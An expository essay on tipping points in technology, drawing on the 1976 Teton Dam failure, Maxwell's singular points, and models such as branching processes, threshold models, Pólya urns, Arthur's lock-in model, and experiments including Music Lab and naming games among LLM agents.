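# Tipping points in technological progress: how small causes can have very large effects, and how to show that a given moment is one

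## What the dam-burst comparison says about sudden change

A tipping point in technological progress is a level beyond which a change feeds itself and no longer needs the push that started it. Most progress has no such point. Engineers make a component slightly cheaper, a firm copies a rival's process, and thousands of such steps add up to the trend. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, the economist Robin Hanson says innovation is quite smooth on the largest scales because it consists mostly of many small, largely independent lumps, and even the rare bigger lump moves the overall curve only slightly.

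Occasionally, though, a small event seems to decide a very large outcome. A pivotal moment is a time when a small difference in events or choices makes a large and lasting difference to what follows, and people have claimed that status for many inventions, accidents and decisions. Whether such a claim deserves belief depends on exactly what it means. A burst dam is a useful example for distinguishing the possible meanings, because engineers can take apart the remains and find out why it failed.

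### Teton Dam, 5 June 1976

The US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams in the western states, finished the embankment of Teton Dam in eastern Idaho in November 1975. The earth embankment was 305 feet high and about 3,100 feet long, with a core of compacted wind-blown silt. Because open cracks ran through the volcanic rock of both canyon walls, the designers cut a deep trench through the worst of the rock, filled it with the same silt, and had contractors pump cement grout into the rock underneath. The reservoir had begun to fill on 3 October, before the embankment was complete. Eight months later the water was 3.3 feet below the sill of the spillway, the channel that carries off surplus water.

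In *Failure of Teton Dam*, the report of an independent panel of engineers and geologists, Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues (1976) used photographs and sworn eyewitness testimony to reconstruct what happened next. On 3 June small springs appeared in the canyon wall, at least 1,400 feet downstream, with a combined flow of about 100 gallons a minute. Robert Robison, the engineer in charge of construction, took them for a good sign because the water was clean enough to drink and the ground seemed to be responding normally to a filling reservoir. Another clear spring, flowing at about 20 gallons a minute, appeared nearer the dam on 4 June. An inspector watched both faces of the dam until dark that evening and saw nothing wrong.

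| Time on 5 June | What witnesses saw | Estimated flow, cubic feet per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Damp patches and a trickle where the dam meets the right-hand canyon wall | Very small |
| 8:30 | Muddy water at the foot of the dam | 20 to 30 |
| 9:00 | The same leak, larger, and a second one about 130 feet below the crest | 40 to 50, and 2 |
| 10:00 to 10:30 | A new leak through the embankment itself, from a tunnel about 6 feet across | 15 and rising |
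| 10:45 to 11:20 | Bulldozers try to fill the hole and fall into it; a whirlpool forms in the reservoir | No estimate |
| 11:55 | The crest collapses | No estimate |

The reservoir drained in less than six hours, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Teton Dam History*. Its capacity and surface area imply that it held roughly 250,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), so the outflow must have averaged about half a million cubic feet per second, some 20,000 times the leak at 8:30 a.m. A web compilation, *Teton Dam Failure*, gives a flow of more than a million cubic feet per second. That is believable as a peak given this average, although the page also says the water broke through by 11 a.m., which the photographs contradict. Chadwick and colleagues attribute 14 deaths and between $400 million and $1 billion in damage to the failure; the Bureau's *The Teton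 Basin Project* counts 11 deaths.

The dam failed through internal erosion, which engineers call piping. Water came through cracks in the rock and carried away some of the silt in the trench. This opened tunnels that let through more water, which carried away more silt. The silt was strong as well as easy to erode, so the tunnels stayed open as they grew. According to Chadwick and colleagues, they had become large before anything was visible on the downstream side.

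### Four conditions

Four things had to be in place for a leak to do this, and each has a counterpart in technology.

The flood first required stored potential, which was the eight months of river water behind the dam. That water accounted for the flood's entire size, since the same leak in the bank of a farm pond would only have wetted a field. In technology, the stored potential is whatever has built up but not yet had its effect, such as scientific results that nobody has put together or a need among buyers that no product meets.

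A dam-burst releases so much water at once because the dam had kept the river from carrying it away as it arrived. In technology, the barrier can be a missing component, a prohibition or a price that is still too high. This gives a rough check on claims about pent-up progress. If nobody can name the barrier that stopped people from taking a step earlier, it is doubtful that much progress had built up.

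The breach widened itself, which most leaks don't do. Chadwick and colleagues regarded some leakage through the foundation as inevitable, and they faulted the design for lacking measures to make it harmless. A trigger, the small event that releases the stored potential, can therefore work only where each bit of change makes the next bit easier. A very small difference can decide whether a change keeps growing or dies out. In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, gives the example of Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. Its reproduction factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, was 1.0006. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

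The dam burst was also hard to reverse, because nobody could put the water back. When a technological change is easy to undo, people will undo it if they dislike the result, and the small event that began it leaves little trace. Economists use the term "lock-in" for a state that has become too difficult or expensive to leave, even for a better alternative.

The dam-burst comparison is limited in two ways. An operator can read the level of a reservoir off a gauge, but there is no gauge for how much unused knowledge a society has accumulated. Inferring that amount afterwards from the size of the effect is circular, because any large change would then prove that a great deal of knowledge had accumulated. A reservoir is also finite, so the flood ends when the water runs out. A new technology may add to the stock of knowledge that drives it, for instance by making research cheaper, and the comparison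 doesn't help predict where such a process stops.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a technology "burst like a dam" may mean that the change was abrupt, that it was large, that it depended on something small, or that somebody could have recognised the moment and steered it. People shift between these claims without noticing, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, the filling of the reservoir was a large change but took eight months, while flipping a light switch makes an abrupt change of no importance.

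The Teton dam failure was indisputably large, but how sudden it seems depends on where it is viewed from. An observer on the canyon rim would have seen the crest collapse less than five hours after the first damp patch appeared. Erosion inside the embankment must have started earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier because the dam had too few instruments. A technological trend can look abrupt for the same reason, if nobody measures it until late in the process.

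The flood started from a small leak. Chadwick and colleagues narrowed the origin down to two possibilities, badly sealed rock just beneath the grout or a crack in the silt of the trench, but couldn't determine which because the flood had carried the evidence away. Either could have caused the flood on its own, which suggests that the particular leak mattered little. The rock had so many open joints, and the fill eroded so easily, that water was going to get through somewhere. An outcome that many different small events could have produced does not depend on any one of them.

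The comparison partly supports the claim about steering. Nobody could stop the breach that morning. The bulldozers went in at about 10:45 and were lost within some 35 minutes. The case study *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)* adds that the outlet works, which operators would normally use to lower a reservoir, were still unfinished, and that the Bureau had gone ahead with the first filling anyway. People could still get out of the way, and the panel believed that warnings downstream had been timely.

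The dam's designers could have prevented the failure years earlier, before anything dramatic was visible. A review group at the Department of the Interior found that suitable defences were within the state of the art when the Bureau designed the dam, and that the designers should have used them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised the Bureau for having no independent check on its design decisions and for ignoring a lesson about controlled filling from another dam that had almost failed about ten years before. Although warnings are easier to find in hindsight, and the Bureau was following practices it had developed over many years, the near-failure was on record at the time, as were the results of a 1969 grouting trial indicating that this rock would be difficult to seal.

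### Timing and direction

A counterfactual is what would have happened had an event not occurred. Nobody can observe one, so any claim about it has to rest on an argument about causes. Whoever makes the claim must also specify what replaces the missing event, since different replacements give different answers.

At Teton, whether the dam failed depended on its design, and the rate of filling affected only the timing. The outlet works were late, so the Bureau could not hold the filling to the planned rate. Chadwick and colleagues concluded that this did not cause the failure. They judged that a slower filling would only have delayed a similar failure, because the joints in the rock would have been just as open and the silt just as erodible. By the same reasoning, the dam would probably have survived with a design that collected the leaking water and led it off safely.

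The same distinction applies to inventions. Suppose an inventor had fallen ill in the decisive year. If a rival would have produced much the same device eighteen months later, the illness would have changed only the timing. If the rival was working on an incompatible device, and manufacturers would have built their factories around that one instead, the illness would have changed the direction as well. Claims about pivotal moments are usually about direction, but the evidence offered for them, such as a dramatic date or a sudden rise in a curve, often bears only on timing.

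A change in timing can still matter. Teton Dam's crest gave way shortly before noon, in full view of people who could telephone warnings. The same breach at three in the morning would very likely have killed many more people. An argument that an event did not matter because it only changed when something happened must therefore also show that nothing else important depended on the timing.

The dam is a poor model for the direction of sudden change, because the water behind it has only one valley to run into. A better model is more than a century old.

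### Maxwell's singular points

On 11 February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club on whether the progress of physics favours determinism or free will. *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* calls a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state changes its future state only by an infinitely small amount. A system is unstable when such a change may produce a finite difference in a finite time. Prediction then fails because everyone's knowledge of the present is only approximate.

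Maxwell's first illustration is a ray of light passing through a crystal. In most directions, turning the incoming ray slightly also turns the outgoing ray slightly. But certain crystals have two special directions, among infinitely many, near which a slight turn of the incoming ray produces a large turn of the outgoing one. His second illustration is gun-cotton, an explosive whose conditions of detonation chemists of the time understood poorly. Maxwell remarks that they cared less about predicting when it would explode by itself than about finding a kind that never had, even with slight irregularities in manufacture and storage. The Teton investigators gave dam designers nearly the same advice a century later.

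All such cases, he continues, have one thing in common. The system holds potential energy that cannot begin to turn into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration, and the work needed to bring it there may be infinitesimally small and "in general bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that kindles a forest and the spore that blights the potatoes. He describes the stored potential and the barrier precisely, but he only implies the breach that widens itself, through the spark and the spore, and he doesn't mention the difficulty of return. His description also fits the gun-cotton much better than the crystal, where no stored energy is released and the ray only takes a different path.

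The same name therefore covers two different ideas: a small cause can release something large, or it can select between outcomes. Maxwell uses a separate image for the second, a watershed where "an imperceptible deviation" determines which of two valleys a traveller descends into. This kind of change doesn't require a sudden release and may be slow. A pivotal moment in the full sense usually needs both enough stored potential to make the result large and more than one possible outcome.

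Maxwell writes that more complex things have more singular points, and that "all great results produced by human endeavour" depend on taking advantage of them. He offers no evidence for the second claim, which fits poorly with a record of innovation that consists mostly of small steps. Yet he also holds that singular points are by nature isolated and make up no appreciable fraction of the course of a life, so statistical methods can often predict human conduct, above all in crowds. In technology, hundreds of people working independently on the same problem resemble the crowd, and one person's luck tends to have little effect on the overall result. Chance matters more when the outcome depends on a single decision by one committee, because there are no other independent efforts to average it out.

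### Judging the odds beforehand

Investigators of a burst dam know that it burst, but someone who claims that the present moment is pivotal has to argue before the outcome is known. To do that, they need three ideas from probability as well as the counterfactual.

The base rate is how often something is true in similar cases, before anyone considers the details of the case at hand. Teton was the first dam to collapse in the Bureau of Reclamation's history of nearly 75 years. An engineer who saw a clear spring on 3 June 1976 and asked how often the Bureau's dams collapse would have found that none ever had. Calm was therefore a reasonable starting point, although the chance of collapse was not zero.

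The base rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used for comparison. Teton was a Bureau dam, but it was also a dam in its first filling, when the structure meets the full pressure of the water for the first time, and one of the much smaller number of dams with erodible silt packed against cracked rock. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer examples, and there is no rule for how narrow it should be. Hanson's view of innovation shows how much the choice can matter. He finds hardly any single innovations that moved the overall curve, but among changes in the process of innovation itself, which he calls meta-innovation, he counts at least four enormous jumps, with very little in between. Anyone who expects a new technology to cause a jump of that size has to show that it is a meta-innovation, a class with few past cases.

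The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Sound dams and dams about to fail both leak some clear water, so the springs of 3 June had a ratio close to one and gave Robison little evidence either way. Muddy water is stronger evidence because the mud may come from the dam itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that muddy leaks appear at 60 per cent of dams that are eroding from within and at 3 per cent of those that are not. The ratio is then 20, so by Bayes' rule an observer should multiply the base-rate odds of erosion by 20. An event that is equally common whether or not anything follows has a ratio of one and should leave the odds unchanged, however spectacular it is.

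## Mathematical models of small causes with large effects

The leak at Teton grew because each bit of erosion made the next bit easier. Feedback of this kind is common and usually has no large effect. With a few simple models, we can calculate how strong the feedback must be before a small event can have a very large effect. We also see how much we need to know about a situation to do the calculation.

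### The reproduction factor

Suppose that each event causes k further events on average. The events might be fissions in a reactor, purchases that follow a friend's recommendation, or inventions that make other inventions possible. One event leads to k events in the next generation, k² in the generation after that, and so on, for a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

When k is below 1, the terms shrink and their total, T, is finite. Everything after the first event amounts to k copies of the whole process, so T = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k). The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an event, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a much smaller step, adds 900.

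One event can therefore lead to a total effect a thousand times its own without the process passing a tipping point. If k is 0.999 and one outside event arrives per generation, activity settles at 1,000 events per generation, but it fades once the outside events stop.

Above k = 1 the sum has no limit, and growth can continue without outside help, though it may be slow. At k = 1.0006, the value for Fermi's first reactor, the number of events per generation takes about 1,155 generations to double. That is a little over a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 96 years if it lasts a month, as it might for a product that spreads by word of mouth. To know how fast a process grows past the tipping point, one must therefore also know how long a generation lasts. When k is close to 1, it is also hard to tell which side of the tipping point a process is on. After 100 generations,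 a process with k = 0.999 still runs at 90 per cent of its original level, and one with k = 1.001 has reached only 110 per cent.

These figures are averages, and single cases can differ greatly from them by chance. Probabilists call the chance version of this model a branching process. The number of further events that each event causes usually follows a Poisson distribution with mean k when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance. With this distribution and k = 0.99, the average total is still 100 events, but about half of all chains contain only one or two. A few very long chains account for most of the average.

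Luck matters just as much slightly above k = 1. At k = 1.0006, a single event has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of starting growth that never dies out, compared with about 80 per cent at k = 2. A failed start is poor evidence that a technology cannot spread. But if 5,000 people independently make a start at k = 1.0006, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99 per cent. Nobody could predict which start would succeed, and it would hardly matter, just as it hardly mattered which crack let the water through at Teton.

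### Thresholds in a crowd

A branching process treats every cause as separate, so the tenth friend who recommends a product has the same effect as the first. But people often wait until enough others have acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also lists the adoption of innovations as a use of the model.

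In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

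Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less. If a share r has joined at one moment, a share F(r) will have joined at the next, and the process stops when F(r) = r. The slope of F corresponds to the reproduction factor, because it is the number of people who join in response to each additional participant. A small push fades where the slope is below 1 and grows where it is above 1.

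In Granovetter's crowd the slope is exactly 1 everywhere. Fontanari (2026) points out in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* that in an infinitely large crowd of this type, every level of participation is an equilibrium. This is why one person can make such a difference. The example works because the slope is exactly at the boundary, and there is no general reason to expect that of a real crowd or market.

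In a less contrived example, Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, then varied the standard deviation. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average threshold is the same before and after the jump, so a survey of average attitudes would miss the tipping point.

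Chance affects the outcome when crowds form at random. Suppose 100 people gather at random in a city whose population has evenly spread thresholds. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of such crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and that in another 14 per cent one person starts but nobody has a threshold low enough to follow. About half of all such crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and two cities with the same distribution of thresholds can have very different histories of rioting.

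A sharp threshold also doesn't guarantee a sharp change in the outcome. Fontanari adds one instigator to a crowd with random thresholds and varies the mix of willing and reluctant people. For one family of crowds, the final share of participants jumps from none to everybody as the mix passes a critical point. If the crowd also contains many stubborn holdouts, the share instead rises very smoothly from zero. The boundary is also blurred in crowds of limited size. Increasing the crowd from 100 people to 10,000 narrows the blurred zone tenfold in the first family but only about halves it when there are many holdouts.

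The simple model assumes that everyone sees everyone else, that thresholds stay fixed during the episode and that people count correctly. Dropping these assumptions often weakens the result. Granovetter's group simulated crowds in which friends' behaviour counts for more than strangers'. When thresholds ran from 0 to 99, the most common outcome was a single rioter in most of the settings they tried. The outcome varied far less in the crowd where nobody had a threshold of 1, and rarely exceeded five to ten rioters.

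*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes how adding links to a network first makes large cascades easier and eventually suppresses them, because each contact has less influence on a person who has many. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the collective result less sensitive to small differences in the crowd, and so more predictable. This could happen because someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing only one rioter, so the riot no longer stops for lack of someone with a threshold of 1.

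### Urns and early luck

Riot models deal with whether something happens. For a choice between technologies, the standard starting point is an urn model that the mathematician George Pólya helped introduce in 1923. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball can represent a customer who picks a technology by copying a random earlier customer.

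The chance of drawing red always equals the current share of red, so the expected final share also equals the current share. It starts at 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one white, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. If the first draw is white, it falls to 1/3. After 100 draws that split evenly, the urn holds 51 balls of each colour. The next draw moves the expected final share of red to either 52/103 or 51/103, about 50.5 or 49.5 per cent. The colour drawn now makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with 33 on the first draw.

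White still ends up ahead in a quarter of the histories that begin with red, so even the first draw doesn't determine which colour will lead. Before that draw, the long-run share of red is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, as *Generic Behaviour of Strongly Reinforced Polya Urns* (2016) notes. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* applies the urn model to two computer makers, neither of which is clearly better, whose market shares settle at levels determined by chance.

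In the basic urn, early events matter, but no technology takes the whole market. A winner-take-all outcome requires stronger feedback. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the example of electric cars, where each sale encourages more charging stations and so makes the next electric car more attractive. In a simple version of the model, a technology with n customers has an attractiveness of n^β, and the next customer chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total attractiveness. The exponent β measures the strength of the feedback, and β = 1 gives Pólya's urn.

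| Feedback exponent β | Chance that the next customer chooses a technology with 60 of the first 100 | Long-run result for two equally good technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares, whatever happened early on |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a level that early luck largely determines |
| 2 | 69% | One technology wins all but a finite number of customers |

When β is below 1, a leader attracts less than its current share of new customers and its lead erodes, but when β is above 1, it attracts more than its share. Gottfried and Grosskinsky explain the complete takeover by giving each technology its own clock, which rings each time the technology gains a customer. The average wait between customer n and the next one is 1/n^β. The order in which the clocks ring then has the same probabilities as the order of customers' choices. At β = 2 the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on,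 which add up to only about 1.64. A technology would therefore collect infinitely many customers in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves its rival with a finite number for ever. At β = 1 the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so both technologies keep gaining customers.

Strong feedback makes the period in which luck matters very short. If each technology starts with one customer and β = 2, then once one technology has won the next customer, there is a 54 per cent chance that its rival never wins another. Small events have almost no effect in a market that is already large. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* finds that in a large urn with such feedback and 52 per cent of the balls on one side, that share will very probably never fall even to 51 per cent. An event that can be pivotal near the start of such a market would almost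 certainly not be pivotal a few years later.

### Arthur's competing technologies

In an urn model, buyers choose at random, but the economist W. Brian Arthur got a similar result with buyers who choose sensibly. He worked out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

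A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its use. When two such technologies, A and B, compete, buyers who prefer A get a value of a + r·n_A from A and b + r·n_B from B, where a is greater than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. These buyers switch to B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r. The same rule applies in reverse to buyers who prefer B.

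At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once either technology's lead is large enough to outweigh the preference of buyers who favor the other, everyone picks the leader. Each choice then widens the lead, and the market is locked in. Suppose a natural preference is worth as much as 9.5 earlier adopters, so that a lead of ten overrides it. Lock-in then happens after 100 sales on average, and each technology wins half the time. Weaker feedback delays lock-in in this model but doesn't prevent it. For example, halving r, the strength of the feedback, doubles the required lead to 20 and raises the average to 400 sales.

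In Arthur's model, an economist who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would win but not which one, because the winner depends on the order in which the buyers arrive. When an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, it is called path dependence. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes this from sensitivity to initial conditions. Every run of Arthur's model can begin in exactly the same state and diverge because of what happens afterwards.

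Arthur defines "small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge. A trade fair or a salesman's illness is a small event if the observer's model leaves it out. How much of an outcome seems accidental therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows.

If r is negative instead, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Buyers then favour whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly in the long run regardless of who buys first. A small subsidy always has some effect in such a market, but under increasing returns it has no effect after lock-in, because the gap it would have to close keeps growing. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the start.

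His model also allows an inferior technology to win without an accident. For example, identical buyers might value technology A at 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, and technology B at 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. The hundredth buyer gets a value of 109, but would have got 305 if everyone had chosen B. No small event caused this outcome, and rerunning the history would produce it every time. Showing that the worse technology won is therefore not enough to show that chance decided it.

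### What stops the growth

Growth can run away in all of these models because they hold something constant that rarely stays constant in practice. The simplest limit is saturation. If each buyer's recommendations reach people at random, some will reach people who already own the product. With k = 2 at the start, the effective reproduction factor falls to 1 once half the market has bought, and sales end at about 80 per cent of the market. With k = 1.0006 at the start, they end at about 0.12 per cent, so a process that barely passes the tipping point in a limited market stays small.

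Diminishing returns have a similar effect even when the market is unlimited. Suppose each improvement to a machine initially leads to 1.2 further improvements, but this factor falls by 1 per cent every generation because the easiest improvements are made first. The number of improvements per generation peaks after 19 generations at under six times its starting level, then declines. Someone who measured k at the start and assumed it would stay constant would have predicted a 32-fold rise by then, and continued growth after that. The same issue arises for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

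Arthur found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out at different levels. Differences between users can also keep both in use. He cites two kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market into the 1920s. Both lasted because one was more efficient, the other could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to cotton of different qualities.

Copying weakens lock-in too. Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, but each improves mainly through its own use. If the makers of each technology could copy every improvement in the other, both technologies would gain r from each sale of either one. The gains would cancel out when a buyer compared the two, so no lead would override the buyer's preference. If the makers could copy half of each improvement, lock-in would require a lead of 20 instead of ten, and the average wait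 would rise from 100 sales to 400. If they could copy nine-tenths, the average wait would be more than 9,000 sales. So anyone who claims that an early lead was decisive has to explain what the leader had that its rivals could not imitate. A network of users or a stock of compatible equipment is harder to copy than a clever design.

Arthur's model may understate the tendency towards lock-in, because it assumes that buyers don't think about what later buyers will do. If they did, he argues, their expectations could strengthen that tendency, since a technology that people expect to win is a safer purchase.

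### From a model to a particular case

Each model shows that small causes can have very large effects under certain conditions, but checking whether a given situation meets those conditions mostly requires quantities that nobody can measure well. For example, if a careful study of a new product estimates k at 1.02, plus or minus 0.05, the true value could be 0.97, at which one sale leads to about 33 in all, or 1.07, at which sales grow until something else stops them. An error of this size would matter little in most other settings, but here it makes it impossible to distinguish a modest success from a tipping point.

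The other models also rely on quantities that are hard to measure. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions can barely be measured in real systems. Thresholds are dispositions, and Granovetter admits that they are hard to measure with confidence before people act.

Observing the outcome doesn't solve this, because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. When many people on a street open their umbrellas at once, they are mostly reacting to the rain and not to each other, an example Granovetter takes from the sociologist Max Weber. People could likewise adopt a technology suddenly because a price cut reached them all on the same day. A large cascade also doesn't prove that the system had passed its tipping point. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) studies populations in which the effect of one person's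 action would die out in the average case. An unusually favourable mix of thresholds can still let that person set off a large cascade, although the probability may be extremely small.

A fair test of a model must estimate its key quantities in one set of cases and predict the outcome in another. Granovetter reports an attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depend on personal characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were almost exact. But nobody could have measured some of the characteristics before the period began, so even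 the good predictions relied partly on hindsight.

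## Experiments that run the same history more than once

Each of those Korean villages had only one history, so nobody could check how easily it might have gone another way. The same is true of every technology. But a researcher who can start the same process many times under the same conditions can count how often it ends the same way. If the runs end differently, the cause must be something too small for the researcher to control.

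In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) illustrate the idea of rerunning history with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. A fan can always say that the book succeeded on its merits and that those publishers missed them. If someone could rerun the world several times from publication day, success in every rerun would support the fan, while success in only some would suggest that chance played a part.

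Even in principle, the test needs many runs and can't identify which small event mattered. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance in each run has a 43 per cent chance of never appearing in eight runs. To find the event that mattered, a researcher has to change one thing on purpose, or restart the process from later points in its history and see when the outcome becomes likely.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

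The best-known experiment of this kind is Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only in who arrived and in what order.

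The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and visitors to a world had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to its most popular song, compared with 7 per cent for an average one. In the second, the site listed the most downloaded songs first, and those chances were almost 50 per cent and 5 per cent.

Seeing other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and would be 0.98 if one of the 48 songs had them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among people in the second experiment who chose independently, it was only 0.19. The coefficient stayed far below the value for a monopoly and levelled off before the experiments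 ended, so the worlds looked more like an urn in which shares settle down than one in which a single colour takes over.

The hits also differed from world to world. Some difference was inevitable, because a world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, and two random groups of visitors will never have quite the same tastes. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006), the researchers allowed for this by splitting the roughly 1,400 independent listeners into random halves, comparing each song's market share in the two halves, and repeating this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other by clearly more than the halves did.

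The differences between worlds were about 50 per cent larger in the second experiment than in the first, which suggests that luck matters more when influence is stronger. This part of the evidence is weaker. Salganik and Watts put the probability of such a large increase arising by chance at about 6 per cent, and the share of women among the visitors rose from 36 to 74 per cent between the two experiments. Some people may also have clicked on the top song simply because it was first in the list.

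If a song's share among independent listeners measures its quality, then quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though almost any other result was possible. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of the first experiment correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in the second. Visitors to different worlds had no contact through the site, so this agreement must come mostly from the songs and the visitors' shared tastes. Quality therefore predicted a song's average result well, but its result in any single world much less well.

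Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international. Influence again made success more unequal and less predictable, but the favourites changed, and the correlation between average ranks fell to 0.52. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. A simpler explanation than bad luck for the song's first result is that it had the wrong audience.

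### How large a minority must be

The small differences in Music Lab were accidental, but in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) introduced one deliberately and varied its size. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Although nobody was rewarded for group-wide agreement or knew how large the group was, every group soon settled on one name.

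The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who always typed a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members. None of these groups adopted the new name, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using it. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members switched to the new name.

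There were only ten groups, but the five with the larger minorities were also the five with the most converts. If the size of the minority made no difference, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 252.

In one pair of groups, the larger minority had only one more member than the smaller one. A single comparison between two sets of people can't show that this small difference caused the large difference in outcome. In the researchers' own model, chance alone can move the tipping point anywhere between about 20 and 30 per cent in groups this small over so few rounds. To show that the extra person was decisive, they would have had to repeat the experiment many times with each size of minority.

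In the model, people remember their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name that seems most likely to succeed. The model correctly predicted 80 per cent of individual choices, although the researchers had estimated the length of memory from the same ten groups. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays well below half of the group. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure is not universal.

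### Groups of language models

Recruiting enough people to run the same group dozens of times is expensive, but software agents cost less. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play a similar naming game. Most groups had 24 agents. Given a prompt containing its last five encounters, each agent picked one of ten letters and earned points for matching its partner. Groups reached agreement with all four models tested, but runs of the same model ended on different letters.

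Some letters were more likely to win than others, even when an agent with no history showed no preference. With two letters to choose from, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter and 56.3 per cent in their third. The bias arose because the model responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed encounters in one order, an agent had an 85 per cent chance of switching to M, but after the same two failures with the letters exchanged, it had only a 45 per cent chance of picking Q. An outcome can therefore look like luck, because no individual favours it, and still be largely predictable from how individuals react to each other.

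The tipping point also depended heavily on the model and on which letter was already established. At one extreme, about 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. At the other, it took 67 per cent, which is a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter on their own. These models are old, and the results vary too much to suggest any particular figure for newer ones.

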